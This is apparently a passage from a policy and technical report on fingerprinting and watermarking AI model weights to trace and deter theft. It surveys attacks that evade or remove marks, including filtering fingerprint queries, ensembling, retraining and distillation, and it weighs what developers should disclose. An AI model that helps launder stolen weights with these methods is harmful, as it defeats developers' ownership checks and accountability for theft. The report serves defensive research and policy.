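
Nobody can run the model from one file out of 772, so a black-box check is impossible. Anthropic could still compress its own saved version from the same point in training in the same way, then compare its numbers with those in the file. If it had not kept that version, it could compare the file with an earlier or later version to look for an intrinsic fingerprint. A planted mark might not help even if the leak were genuine, because a developer that adds its mark after the main training would not have marked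 a copy taken before that training ended.

### How a secret copy could become checkable

A thief who means to keep the model secret may still fail. The developer's options would then depend on what reached it.

A defector from the thief's organisation might bring some of the weights on a drive, which would allow a white-box check. A defector who brought only a story would give investigators nothing to test, but might show them where to look. An informant who still worked there could run a black-box check on the closed network by typing in the secret question and reporting the answer. However, the question might remain in the thief's logs, where a suspicious colleague could find it.

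The developer's government might break into the thief's network. Copying the whole model would be slow and conspicuous, since RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor, and this would apply to the government's hackers too. But they might not need the whole model. The ancestry tool by Bin Adil and Aamir reads only a small fraction of a model, so a well-chosen sample can be enough. To check for a planted mark, the hackers would need to know which part of the file contains the marked weights and copy that part.

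Police could also seize the servers. That would allow the fullest white-box check if they could decrypt the disks, and they might find logs showing who had used the model. Seizure is realistic when the thief is a criminal group or a firm that rents machines in a cooperative country. A foreign warrant is unlikely to reach servers that a state keeps on its own territory.

A second thief might steal the model from the first and publish it, sell it or offer it as a service. The developer could then run whatever check the new use allowed. The first thief may have protected the weights better than the developer did, or much worse, and outsiders have no good way to estimate which. A match would show that the model had leaked, but not how many parties had held it.

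The last possibility is that investigators find the model's output, perhaps in a batch of fraudulent emails or in code left behind after a cyberattack. They could test it only if they had enough text and the developer had built a detectable skew into the weights before the theft. Code is hard to test because a line often has just one correct continuation, which leaves few choices to skew.

Even a clear match in the text would have explanations other than stolen weights. If the model is sold publicly, the attackers may have been customers, and the developer would have to search its logs for the same output. If the model is restricted, somebody may have gained access without taking the weights. In April 2026, a group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos through a vendor's systems and used it continuously from its release (Fortune, 2026). A security executive told the magazine that thousands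 of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A text match would point clearly to stolen weights only if very few people had legitimate access and the developer could account for all of them.

Delay helps the thief in all of these situations. If a secret copy had a 5% chance of being discovered each year, the chance over three years would be only about 14%, and by then newer models may have overtaken the stolen one. A late match could still lead to punishment, but the thief would already have had most of the benefit.

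### The public record

As of early December 2026, no state, criminal group or employee has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights by breaking into a developer's systems or abusing access to them. The numbat upload is an unproven allegation. In 2024, RAND listed two leaks of leading models, LLaMA and Mistral, one of them debatable. Neither began with a break-in at the developer.

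Several incidents in 2026 involved valuable things other than model weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that the release did not expose the model's weights, and Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake. The people who reached Mythos through a vendor in April could use the model but did not obtain a copy of it. Distillation does not copy the weights either. In September, US agencies alleged that six China-based firms had practised it on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

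In the incident closest to classic espionage, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room and hidden in toilet paper, according to a criminal complaint. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with attempting to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights. The charge remains an allegation, and the complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted the recordings for. OpenAI traced the device to the employee by examining it. If the same person had also copied weights without leaving a trace in the logs, a fingerprint could have revealed the copying only after the copy turned up somewhere.

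This record is a biased sample of thefts because it leaves out any that nobody has discovered. Suppose there have been ten thefts, two by people who wanted to publish the model and eight by states that wanted to hide it. If the public learns of 95% of the first kind and 5% of the second, it will know of an average of 1.9 thefts by people who wanted to publish and 0.4 by states. The first kind would make up more than four-fifths of the known cases but only one-fifth of all thefts. Anyone who judged from the known cases would conclude that stolen weights usually surface.

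The absence of a confirmed state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. An analyst might start with a 30% belief that some state has secretly taken a frontier model, and think the public would have had a 5% chance of learning about such a theft by now. Hearing nothing is almost as likely if the theft happened (95%) as if it did not (100%), so by Bayes' rule the analyst's belief should fall only to about 29%.

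Developers and governments may know of thefts they have not disclosed. A company might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency might do so to protect its source. Any such cases would be better evidence than the public ones of how often hidden copies come to light. The public cases are also poor evidence of whether a mark would survive attempts to disguise a model, since the people who shared LLaMA wanted others to recognise it and had no reason to hide what it was.

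## What does it cost a capable thief to remove or evade a fingerprint?

Evading a fingerprint can cost a thief anywhere from nothing to a sizeable fraction of what the developer spent on training, depending on where the mark is and how the thief plans to use the copy. Most published tests involve cheap attacks on small models, and the designers of the planted mark best suited to weight theft did not try to remove it.

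### A cheap mark that survives light retraining

Brown and colleagues make the strongest case for marking. They compared three defenses against weight theft and called forensic watermarking, their term for a planted mark that records a copy's origin, "both effective and cheap". Of the other two, training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress, and a thief could largely undo a scheme that kept rearranging the weights.

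The record of time and place is 128 bits long. Padding with zeros brings it to 447 bits. An error-correcting code of a type called BCH then adds 64 check bits, for a total of 511. Each bit gets its own faint pattern across *R* weights in one layer, at a strength of

*γ* = 6*σ*/√*R*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. By the formula in the first section, each bit then stands out from the background by a factor of about six. The marking program also adjusts the combined pattern so that, to a first approximation, it has no effect on how the layer handles ordinary text. Later training then tends to leave it alone. The whole computation takes 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip once the weights are loaded, so a developer could easily give every copy a fresh mark.

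Brown and colleagues tested the mark by training the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers. Afterward, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole record.

A 3% error rate would be too high for the code in its ordinary form. Han's *BCH codes* lists the nearest standard code, which carries 448 bits of data in 511, as able to correct seven errors, or about 1.4%, whereas a 3% rate would produce about 15. Since the decoder succeeded, the true error rate was probably well below the 3% ceiling. The padding could also provide some margin, because a decoder can ignore errors in the 319 bits known to be zero, and 3% of the remaining 192 bits is only about six errors.

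A thief who damages the record until it can't be read hides which server the copy came from, but the developer may still recognise the model as its own. An unrelated model would disagree with any given record on about half of the 511 bits, with a standard deviation of about 11 bits. A copy that disagreed on only 30% would be nine standard deviations below that average, too far to attribute to chance.

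A thief who attacks such a mark with random noise alone would have to add noise about three times as large as the normal spread of the weights to reach even a 3% error rate, and that much noise would wreck the model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for a different mark, which persisted in experiments unless the attacker changed the weights so much that text quality fell significantly.

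But a capable thief would look for a more selective way to remove the mark than adding noise, and Brown and colleagues say that they did not test deliberate removal. They also report no test of the mark against the method of theft their paper describes, in which the thief compresses the weights to smuggle them out, then retrains the model to repair the damage. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, they achieved roughly sixteenfold compression, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The retraining used about a billion tokens, which is about 0.01% of the 7 trillion in the model's original training but some 800 times as many as in the test of the mark.

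A thief who followed this method would therefore put the mark under far more strain than the published test did, without trying to remove it. The mark might survive because it is spread over many weights, so the errors from compression could largely cancel out when the developer adds them up. The effect of the retraining is harder to guess, but a cheap experiment could measure it.

### Filtering a public service

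Checking for Brown and colleagues' mark requires access to the suspect weights. If the developer can only query the suspect model, the evidence favours the thief. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten black-box schemes as a thief would who was serving a stolen model to ordinary customers. They assumed the attacker has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the random choices used to produce the secret questions and answers. They also assumed the attacker has no other model of the same quality, since anyone who did would have little use for the stolen one.

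These attacks mostly work through the software around the model. A memorised secret answer tends to have an unusually high probability in the model's output, so the software can detect and suppress it. Some schemes use questions that look like gibberish, and the software can block those. One scheme skews the model's word choices on a particular subject, such as health. The skew also appears in other subjects, where an attacker can learn to recognise part of it.

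| Kind of scheme | Schemes tested | Fingerprint queries that failed | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | 6 | 100% for five, 94% for one | Almost none to about 10% |
| Unnatural questions | 3 | 100% | Almost none |
| Skewed word choice in one subject | 1 | 65% | About 8% |

Nasery and colleagues measured usefulness as average accuracy on four tests, which covered following instructions, mathematics, advanced science and factual recall. The models had about 1 billion to 8 billion weights and were mainly chat models. The team did not study models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

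The failure rates are per query, so they overstate the thief's chance of escaping. In the Chain & Hash scheme, every query failed if the developer required the secret word to come first in the reply, but 95% failed if the word could appear anywhere. With 128 secret questions, a 95% failure rate would still leave about six correct answers, which an unrelated model would be unlikely to give.

The same reasoning applies to the scheme that skews word choice. After the attack, about 35 of every 100 answers still passed a statistical test that unmarked text should pass only about once in 100 tries. A developer who pooled the answers would have little doubt that the model carried the mark. But Nasery and colleagues warn that the thief could learn from repeated questions about one subject that this subject carries the mark, and then block it.

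Filtering also leaves most marks in the weights. A developer that obtained the weights could run the model without the filter and ask the secret questions again. Nasery and colleagues did not attack white-box marks, so their results don't show how well a mark like Brown and colleagues' would resist attack.

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, studied a thief who has other good models. They combined the output of one fingerprinted model with that of two others that did not produce its secret answers, so the other two outweighed it. One version of the attack suppressed every secret answer in all three fingerprinting schemes they tested, and matched or beat the best single model in the group on ordinary tasks. Another suppressed between 78% and 100% on average, depending on the scheme.

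Running three models takes roughly three times as much computing as running one. Combining them also works best when the three are about equally good, and all the models in the main experiments had 7 or 8 billion weights. Someone who stole the best model in the world would have to combine it with weaker ones, and might lose some of the advantage that made it worth stealing.

### Newer schemes

Several recent designs avoid fixed secret answers. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. They later give a suspect model the first half of each text and measure how closely its continuation matches the real second half. A score of 100% means the test separates the planted texts perfectly from unfamiliar ones, and 50% means it does no better than guessing.

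Marked models scored 100% at first, and one still scored close to 100% after the team merged it with another model. After further training on three public datasets, scores ranged from 62% to 100%. An unmarked model scored 55%, so a score of 62% would be weak evidence of theft. The tests did not include a thief who deliberately tried to erase the model's knowledge of the families.

EverTracer, the scheme that plants 100 ordinary news texts, also had mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that after further training, the test recognised 15% to 98% of the texts, depending on the model and the data. After pruning, which deletes parts of the model that seem unimportant, it recognised 13% to 72%. Chance can account for up to 5%, so 13% would be weak evidence. The scheme's designers wrote in 2025 that researchers had yet to study systematically how a thief might erase memorised text to avoid detection.

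The most promising results for a black-box mark come from PROSE, a scheme that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *The Shape of Ownership*. They train a model to end its answers on one subject, such as mathematics, with sentences that follow a few private patterns. A pattern might fix how the final sentence relates a calculation to its result, while leaving the words and numbers free. The developer asks 100 ordinary questions and counts the answers that fit. Answers from unmarked models fit at most about 3% of the time. The developer claims a match only if more than 22 answers fit, which keeps the chance of a false match below one in 1,000.

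Sun and colleagues detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition they tested. The conditions included compression, pruning and translating the answers into another language and back. In one model trained to show the mark in mathematics, it appeared in 98 of 100 mathematics answers and in none of 500 answers to other tests. The questions used to check for the mark look like normal traffic, so a filter has no obvious reason to block them. But the researchers mainly considered attackers who don't know the private patterns. They expect that someone who saw enough of the developer's queries might work out some of the patterns and train against them, but leave that problem to future research.

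Experimental results conflict even for the simplest attack, ordinary further training. Fu and colleagues found that it removed none of the secret answers in three schemes. The KinGuard team found that it completely erased two of those schemes from both LLaMA models they tried. Sun and colleagues saw one of the two survive three of four rounds of training and the other survive two. The teams used different models and planted the fingerprints in different ways, so a developer can't safely assume that any one result applies to its own model.

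### Whether marks pass through distillation

A thief with enough computing power can distil the stolen model (the teacher) into a new model (the student) with fresh weights. Comparing weights won't reveal the theft, so the developer has to hope that the student has picked up a mark from the teacher's behaviour.

Marks in a teacher model's text pass fairly readily to students trained on it. In *TextSeal* (2026), all three watermarks tested transferred to a student well above the detection threshold. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words to leave a strong trace in any student. Their method gave more confident detection than earlier ones with little loss of quality, even when they did not know the student's architecture.

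These two methods suit a developer whose customers are copying its model through its own service, but they are much less useful after a theft of weights. Xu and Robey's method depends on the developer's own software, which a thief leaves out. The test in *TextSeal* feeds the student model its own training texts. A developer could recover those texts from its logs if a customer had collected them, but a thief who generates them on private machines leaves no such logs.

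PROSE is more relevant because its mark is in the weights. Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers and varied how many were about mathematics. The developer could not detect the mark when none were, but when 5% were, it appeared in 57 of 100 student answers, above the threshold of 22. Five rival schemes failed all of these tests. A thief who wanted a generally capable student would find it hard to leave out mathematics, but might do so if they knew where the mark was.

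A thief with the weights also has more choice than a customer about what a student model should imitate. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) describes a mark with one version in a model's internal features and another in its output scores. A student that imitated the features inherited the first version with only 2.66% of its bits wrong, but one that imitated the output scores had 48.12% wrong, about what guessing would give. The version in the output scores showed the opposite pattern. A developer can't know which the thief will copy, so it would want to mark both.

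Even an inherited mark may be weak or removable. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) examines watermarks that skew the choice of each word according to the few words before it. A student model learns the skew well for common sequences but hardly at all for rare ones, so the inherited mark fades sharply as the watermark depends on more preceding words. The paper also describes ways for a thief to estimate the inherited skew and cancel it when the student runs.

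An intrinsic fingerprint can survive distillation in weights that the student inherits. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarity scores of at least 0.987 between a Qwen base model and students that started from its weights and then trained on another model's outputs. Because the test compared the students with their own base model, it doesn't show that a fingerprint passes from a teacher to a student with fresh weights.

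Distillation may also leave the thief with a worse model. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries alone typically perform significantly worse than their teachers. A thief who holds the weights can record the teacher's internal activations as well as its text, so the gap might be smaller.

### The thief's options by cost

Brown and colleagues based their scheme partly on *TATTOOED* (2022), which counts a thief as successful only if removing the mark costs clearly less than building the model did. Most of the thief's options are cheap by that standard.

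| Option | Cost compared with original training | What it evades | What could still expose the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model secretly and leave the marks alone | None | Every check, for as long as the copy stays hidden | Any fingerprint, if the copy gets out |
| Filter a public service | Very little, plus up to about 10% of usefulness | Many black-box checks | Pooled answers, or a check of the weights |
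| Combine the model with others | Little at first, but running costs roughly triple | Black-box checks that rely on secret answers | A check of the weights |
| Train the model further | About 0.01% for a billion tokens | Some planted marks, unpredictably | Intrinsic fingerprints and sturdier planted marks |
| Distil into a new model | Potentially a large fraction | Comparisons of weights and most memorised answers | Marks that pass through behaviour |

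GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Retraining it for 0.014% of the original run, the share used in Brown and colleagues' experiment, would cost about $11,000. Retraining for 1% would cost $780,000, which is within the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. Distillation at a tenth of the original training cost would come to $7.8 million, within an OC4 budget of $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, these costs would be about $140,000, $10 million and $100 million. The last would be a serious expense for a criminal syndicate but not for a leading state.

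The standard in *TATTOOED* may also be too lenient toward the developer, because it assumes the thief could have trained a comparable model for the same money. A state without the necessary methods could not have done so at any price, so it might think it worthwhile to spend half the original training cost on laundering.

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) judges an attack by how much usefulness the model loses, how much training and data the attack requires, and how much the attacker has to know about the mark. A state can usually buy computing time and collect data, but knowledge of the mark is harder to get unless the thief steals the key along with the weights.

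### What the thief cannot confirm

Without the developer's key, a thief can't run the developer's test for the fingerprint. The thief can run substitute tests and train the model until none of them detects the fingerprint, but the developer's test may still detect it.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) demonstrates this with an intrinsic fingerprint that compares how two models process a secret set of test inputs. The attacker knew the whole method except for the secret inputs, so it made up its own inputs and trained the model to fail the comparison on them. The similarity score on those inputs fell quickly towards −1, the lowest possible value, which would look like complete success to the attacker. But the score on the developer's inputs never dropped below the 0.5 needed for a match.

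Learning part of the secret may not be enough to remove the fingerprint either. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the attacker knew half of the planted examples and trained the model to forget them. The model eventually stopped giving the marked responses to those examples, but it still gave at least 70% of the marked responses to the examples that had not leaked. In a version that split the mark into more parts, it still gave at least 80%.

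Fu and colleagues report that one existing method of erasing secret answers suppressed 90 to 100% of them, but it needed different settings for each scheme. A thief who doesn't know which scheme the developer used can't easily find settings that remove the mark and preserve the model's performance, because too little training may leave the mark in place and too much damages the model.

Theorists have proved marks unremovable only under narrow conditions. The proof in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* assumes that the thief changes only one set of values in the last layer. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) shows that some learning tasks allow marks that are secure against fast attackers. Experiments can't prove that a mark is unremovable. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that checking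 an attacked model can show only that one attempt failed, not that all would.

The thief also can't know how many fingerprints there are. Suppose a developer uses five, and the thief has a 90% chance of defeating each. If the chances are independent, the thief has a 59% chance of defeating all five. If the five share a weakness, one attack might defeat them all, and the chance could be as high as 90%. A developer therefore gains more from adding a different kind of fingerprint than from adding more secret questions of the same kind.

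A well-funded thief can reduce its uncertainty about whether an attack will work by practising on models it has marked itself, since most of the methods are public. If an attack worked on 95 of 100 practice models, the thief might reasonably feel confident about the stolen one, but that confidence would be misplaced if the developer had used an unpublished method, or if marks behaved differently in a model hundreds of times larger than those in most of the experiments.

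In the previous section's invented example, a state did best to steal a model and use it secretly. Suppose the gains, penalty and chances stay the same, but every punishment depends on a fingerprint match, which successful laundering prevents. If laundering costs nothing, the state should use the model openly only if it is at least 74% sure that the laundering worked, and otherwise use it secretly.

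The firm in the same example, which had no use for a secret copy, would need to be at least 75% sure before stealing the model at all.

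## Can a fingerprint deter if the scheme has to stay secret?

A thief who doubts that laundering has worked may decide against using a stolen model openly, but will only have that doubt if they suspect a fingerprint. A developer can raise that suspicion by announcing that its models are marked, but the more it reveals about the marks, the easier they become to remove. Governments have the same difficulty with secret weapons. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate it with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth after an American nuclear attack. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it.

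Green and Long describe three choices for a government whose weapon depends on secrecy. If it hides the weapon, it can't deter rivals. If it only claims to have the weapon, rivals may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the weapon, they may work out how to counter it. A developer has slightly more flexibility because it can disclose some parts of a marking scheme and withhold others.

### What a developer can keep secret

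| Disclosure | What it adds to the threat | What it gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| That marks exist | Something to fear, if thieves believe it | A reason to launder the model or keep it hidden |
| The method | Outsiders can judge whether the marks would survive | A chance to practise on other models |
| The key | Anyone can confirm a match | A test of whether laundering has worked, and often a way to remove the mark directly |
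| The location in the weights | Almost nothing | A small target to retrain or replace |
| Which copies carry marks | A warning that leaks can be traced | A reason to look for an unmarked copy, or to compare two marked ones |

A careful thief would probably assume the weights are marked even if the developer never said so, since researchers have published many easy ways to plant marks. Disclosing the key or the mark's location would help a thief far more than it would deter one. Whether to disclose the method is harder to decide, because experts can't judge a mark's durability without knowing how it works.

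*WoE Wrote It?* shows that keeping a fingerprint's location secret can make it harder to remove. Its scheme trains a skew in word choice into three of the many sub-networks, or experts, in a mixture-of-experts model. In one Qwen model, the three are hidden among 1,020 candidates. A thief who knew which three could retrain or disable only those. In tests on two smaller models, a thief who knew only the method could remove the mark by disabling every candidate, but this lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. Disabling a random half left the mark detectable in more than half of the texts. Searching the weights for suspicious experts helped little, because a thief who disabled the most suspicious ones first would have had to disable over 60% of the candidates to catch all three.

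### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A method that many people use will probably leak, but a key is short and easy to replace. If a marking scheme met this standard, a developer could keep only the key secret and publish the method for experts to test.

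Many designers now accept the principle, at least in theory. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026), for example, describes a text watermark in which everything is public except one secret number. Brown and colleagues' faint pattern also has an obvious key, its secret list of positions and directions, but they did not test it against a thief who knew the method and tried to remove it. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten black-box schemes, and most of them fall short of the principle because the attacks worked without the key.

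Keeping the key secret may not be enough, because a thief only wants to destroy the mark and may not need to read it to do so. In tests reported in *WoE Wrote It?*, having another model reword the text cut detection from over 90% to between 35% and 57%, and the attacker did not need to know the key. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) describes an attack that makes a text watermark point to a different customer, again without the key.

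Some schemes also depend on a second secret, the unmarked weights. A thief who had both the marked and unmarked versions of a model could compare them to find the experts marked by the method in *WoE Wrote It?*. Liu and colleagues also assume, for their per-copy marks, that the thief doesn't have the unmarked weights. Depending on this secret is a serious weakness against a thief who is already inside the developer's network. A developer can keep a short key on a device that never connects to a network, but unmarked weights fill terabytes, and researchers may be using them to build the next model. The developer can't delete them either, because the detector in *WoE Wrote It?* needs them. These schemes satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle only if the unmarked weights count as part of the key.

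### What a public match uses up

To convince outsiders of a match, a developer may have to reveal the secret question and answer that produced it. Once these are public, anyone running a stolen copy can block the question. Even a private check could expose the question, because the operator of the suspect service may log it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises developers to assume, as a worst case, that a question becomes public and useless after one test. A check on seized weights is safer, since the thief learns nothing from it unless the developer publishes the details.

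The stock of marks in a stolen copy is fixed on the day of the theft.

Suppose a model has five marks, each usable for one public accusation, and ten services run stolen copies during its useful life. Each service has a 10% chance of being backed by a state, in which case exposing it is worth 100 to the developer. Otherwise a pirate runs it, and exposing it is worth 10. The developer decides in advance how many marks to reserve for state-backed services.

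| Reserved mark | Chance that the developer will need it | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 65 |
| Second | 26% | 26 |
| Third | 7% | 7 |

Exposing a pirate is worth 10, which is more than a third reserved mark is worth, so the developer should reserve two of its five marks and spend the other three on pirates. About nine of the ten services will belong to pirates. If the pirates don't know how many marks the developer has, each faces roughly a one-in-three chance of exposure. But if they know that it started with five and has used three, they can guess that it is saving the last two for something more important. A developer that announces its marks should therefore keep the number secret.

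Mistaken suspicions also use up marks. If half the services the developer tests turn out to be innocent, five marks will produce only two or three accusations.

Planting more questions allows the developer to run more checks, but all the questions share the same weakness. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 in a model with 8 billion weights, with little loss of usefulness. They chose each answer at random from three uncommon words, so an unrelated model would give the right one at most a third of the time, and would get 20 right in a row only about once in 3.5 billion attempts. At 20 questions per check, the developer would have enough for more than 1,200 checks. However, in later attacks, Nasery and colleagues blocked every question they tried from this scheme, so the developer would still need other kinds of marks.

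A developer could also reveal only part of a mark. It could publish the patterns for 60 of the 511 bits in the record that Brown and colleagues plant, and keep the rest secret. An unrelated model would match at least 55 of the 60 only about once in 200 billion attempts. In principle the record could support eight such disclosures, but the first would reveal which layer held the mark, and a thief could then concentrate on retraining that layer.

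### When governments reveal secret weapons

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state may gain by revealing a capability of this kind during a long peacetime rivalry. They argue that a gain is more likely if the state could replace the capability after losing it and if the rival would struggle to counter it. Other scholars have often assumed that governments nearly always hide such capabilities.

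In a 2021 podcast from the journal International Security, Long explains that peacetime matters because a state at war will simply use its secret weapon. If the state reveals the weapon during a crisis, the rival may back down, fix the weakness and return two years later.

Their main case is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept the tracking secret because it had few other ways to get early warning of a major attack and expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure easily. A spy ring led by John Walker gave the secret away, and the Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the ability and believed that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quieter submarines. Navy chiefs discussed the subject openly in Congress, hoping to convince the Soviets that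 competing would cost too much. Long considers this openness fairly effective.

The same two conditions suggest what a developer might disclose about a mark:

| | Hard to remove even if thieves know the method | Easy to remove once thieves know the method |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer has other marks** | Announce it and publish the method | Announce it but hide the method |
| **The developer has no other mark** | Announce it, and publish the method only after private testing | Keep it secret and use it for investigations |

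A mark's place in the table changes when somebody steals the model, because the developer can easily replace a mark before the theft but can't replace one in the stolen copy. The developer can therefore reveal more about the marks in a model it hasn't finished than about those in a model that a thief may already have, provided the two models use different marking methods.

Long's warning about crises also applies. Suppose a developer privately shows a firm the evidence of a match and accepts a promise to stop using the model. The firm can remove the fingerprint from its copy and reopen under another name. The developer then has only interrupted the firm briefly and can't rely on that fingerprint again.

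Governments sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long's 2017 article, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. A developer could similarly let outsiders launder a model and then show that it can still recognise the result, without explaining how.

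Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also favours revealing the ability and hiding the technical details. He adds that a weapon kept extremely secret may perform badly when it is needed, because nobody has practised with it. A fingerprint that no outsider has attacked carries the same risk.

### Ways to make the threat believable

An announcement alone gives thieves no evidence. The developer can add a sealed, dated commitment by publishing a hash before it releases the model. The hash is a short code computed from a file that contains the developer's secret key. Nobody can recover the key from the hash, but when the developer later reveals the file, anyone can confirm that it is the original. *HDMark* (2026) uses this method for a simple kind of classifier. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends that the file also include the detection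 program and the match threshold, so that the developer can't adjust either after seeing the suspect model. The file should also contain a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

A commitment doesn't stop a fraud that the developer prepared in advance. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered images so that many separately trained image classifiers would make the same mistakes on them. An accuser could register those images as a secret test and later use them to falsely claim models that others had trained independently. The attack worked against every scheme they tested, and against Amazon's commercial Rekognition service.

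The hash shows a thief only that the developer has committed to some file, which might be empty. The commitment makes a later match more convincing but does little to make the threat credible when the thief is deciding whether to steal.

A trusted examiner could help a secret fingerprint deter theft. *DAWN* (2019) describes a judge who keeps the submitted material confidential and runs the agreed test, and suggests that software in a protected part of a computer chip could fill this role. Before any theft, an examiner could open the sealed file, confirm that the mark is in the model, launder a copy on the developer's premises and publish only whether the mark survived. Thieves would learn that the threat was real without learning how the mark worked. However, a second organisation would know the key, which would give spies another place to look for it.

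Cryptography can replace some of this trust. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs that let a developer prove, without revealing a secret input, that the input makes a model produce the developer's signature. The proof hides the input from the public, but if the developer has to send the input to a service as a query, the service's operator can still see it. The proof is therefore most useful when the developer already has the suspect weights.

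A developer could also hold a public contest in which it releases a practice model with the same kind of mark but a different key, and invites outsiders to remove the mark. Tests by a scheme's own designers are weaker evidence. *iSeal* (2025) reports that its checks succeeded 100% of the time under attacks that reduced earlier schemes to 0%, but several other schemes also looked robust until outsiders attacked them.

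Contestants would need to find out whether they had succeeded, and that feedback could help them. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a text watermark. Without access to the detector, attackers who changed about 10% of the words removed the mark from 7% of texts. Access to a detector that answered only yes or no raised this to 8%, while access to one that scored every word raised it to 98%. Marks in weights may behave differently, but the result suggests that organisers should give only yes-or-no answers and limit the number of attempts. Even then, the volunteers' failure wouldn't prove that a state with a thousand specialists would fail too.

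The same researchers tested a compromise in which the developer publishes one key and keeps another private. An attacker who uses the public detector to remove the public signal may leave the private one largely intact, and the imbalance reveals the tampering. When attackers changed words aggressively, the public detector almost always failed, but only 0.6% of texts also escaped the private tests. Attackers who stopped sooner escaped 31% of the time, compared with 26% for attackers who had no detector. Rewording the whole text succeeded 99% of the time with the public detector and 81% without it.

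A developer could similarly publish one mark in its weights and keep several others secret. If a suspect copy had all the secret marks but not the public one, that would suggest somebody had removed the public mark on purpose, because its absence would be hard to explain as an accident of ordinary further training.

### Bluffing

A developer could announce marks that it never planted, but this would save it very little because planting a real mark can take almost no effort. A thief should therefore usually believe that announced marks exist, and be more skeptical of claims about how well they survive. A developer that announces nothing may still have a secret mark or an intrinsic fingerprint, so its silence isn't evidence that the model is safe to steal.

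Bluffs can work as long as enough announcements are true. The firm in the earlier invented example would steal a model only if it was at least 75% sure that its laundering would succeed, so a chance of more than 25% that a mark exists and survives is enough to stop it. Suppose every developer announces marks but only half have them, and a real mark survives laundering 60% of the time. The firm then faces a 30% chance of a surviving mark and does not steal. If only 30% of the announcements were true, the chance would fall to 18%, and the firm would steal even from an honest developer unless that developer had more convincing evidence, such as an examiner's report.

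One unpunished theft could have the same effect. In that example, a thief who openly uses a copy with a working mark is punished half the time. If a firm openly used a stolen model and went unpunished, other thieves who knew about the theft should lower their estimate of the chance that the developer has a working mark from 30% to about 18%. An honest developer that was merely unlucky would lose its deterrent, just as a bluffing developer would.

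A state that plans to use the model secretly doesn't need to find out whether the developer is bluffing. But Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can lead rivals to spend money countering a capability they only half understand. A bluff might similarly lead a state to retrain a stolen model as a precaution, even if the developer had planted no marks in it, though a leading state could easily afford the expense.

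## Does the prospect of being named deter states from stealing?

The threat of being named deters a state only if the state expects the response to harm it more than the stolen weights would benefit it. In the notation of the first section, *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅*C* must exceed *G*. The product of the first four probabilities is the probability that the fingerprint leads to attribution, and *p*₅*C* is the expected penalty if it does.

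In an earlier invented example, a state had a 50% chance of being punished if it used a stolen model openly and a 2% chance if it used the model secretly. The table shows one way to reach those figures.

| Step | State releasing a product | State using the model secretly |
|---|---|---|
| The copy becomes checkable | 98% | 5% |
| The mark survives | 80% | 80% |
| The match convinces | 95% | 95% |
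| The match points to the state | 90% | 70% |
| A costly response follows | 75% | 75% |
| **All five** | **50%** | **2%** |

With that example's penalty of 400, releasing a product brings a gain of 150 but an expected penalty of about 200, while secret use brings a gain of 100 and an expected penalty of only 8.

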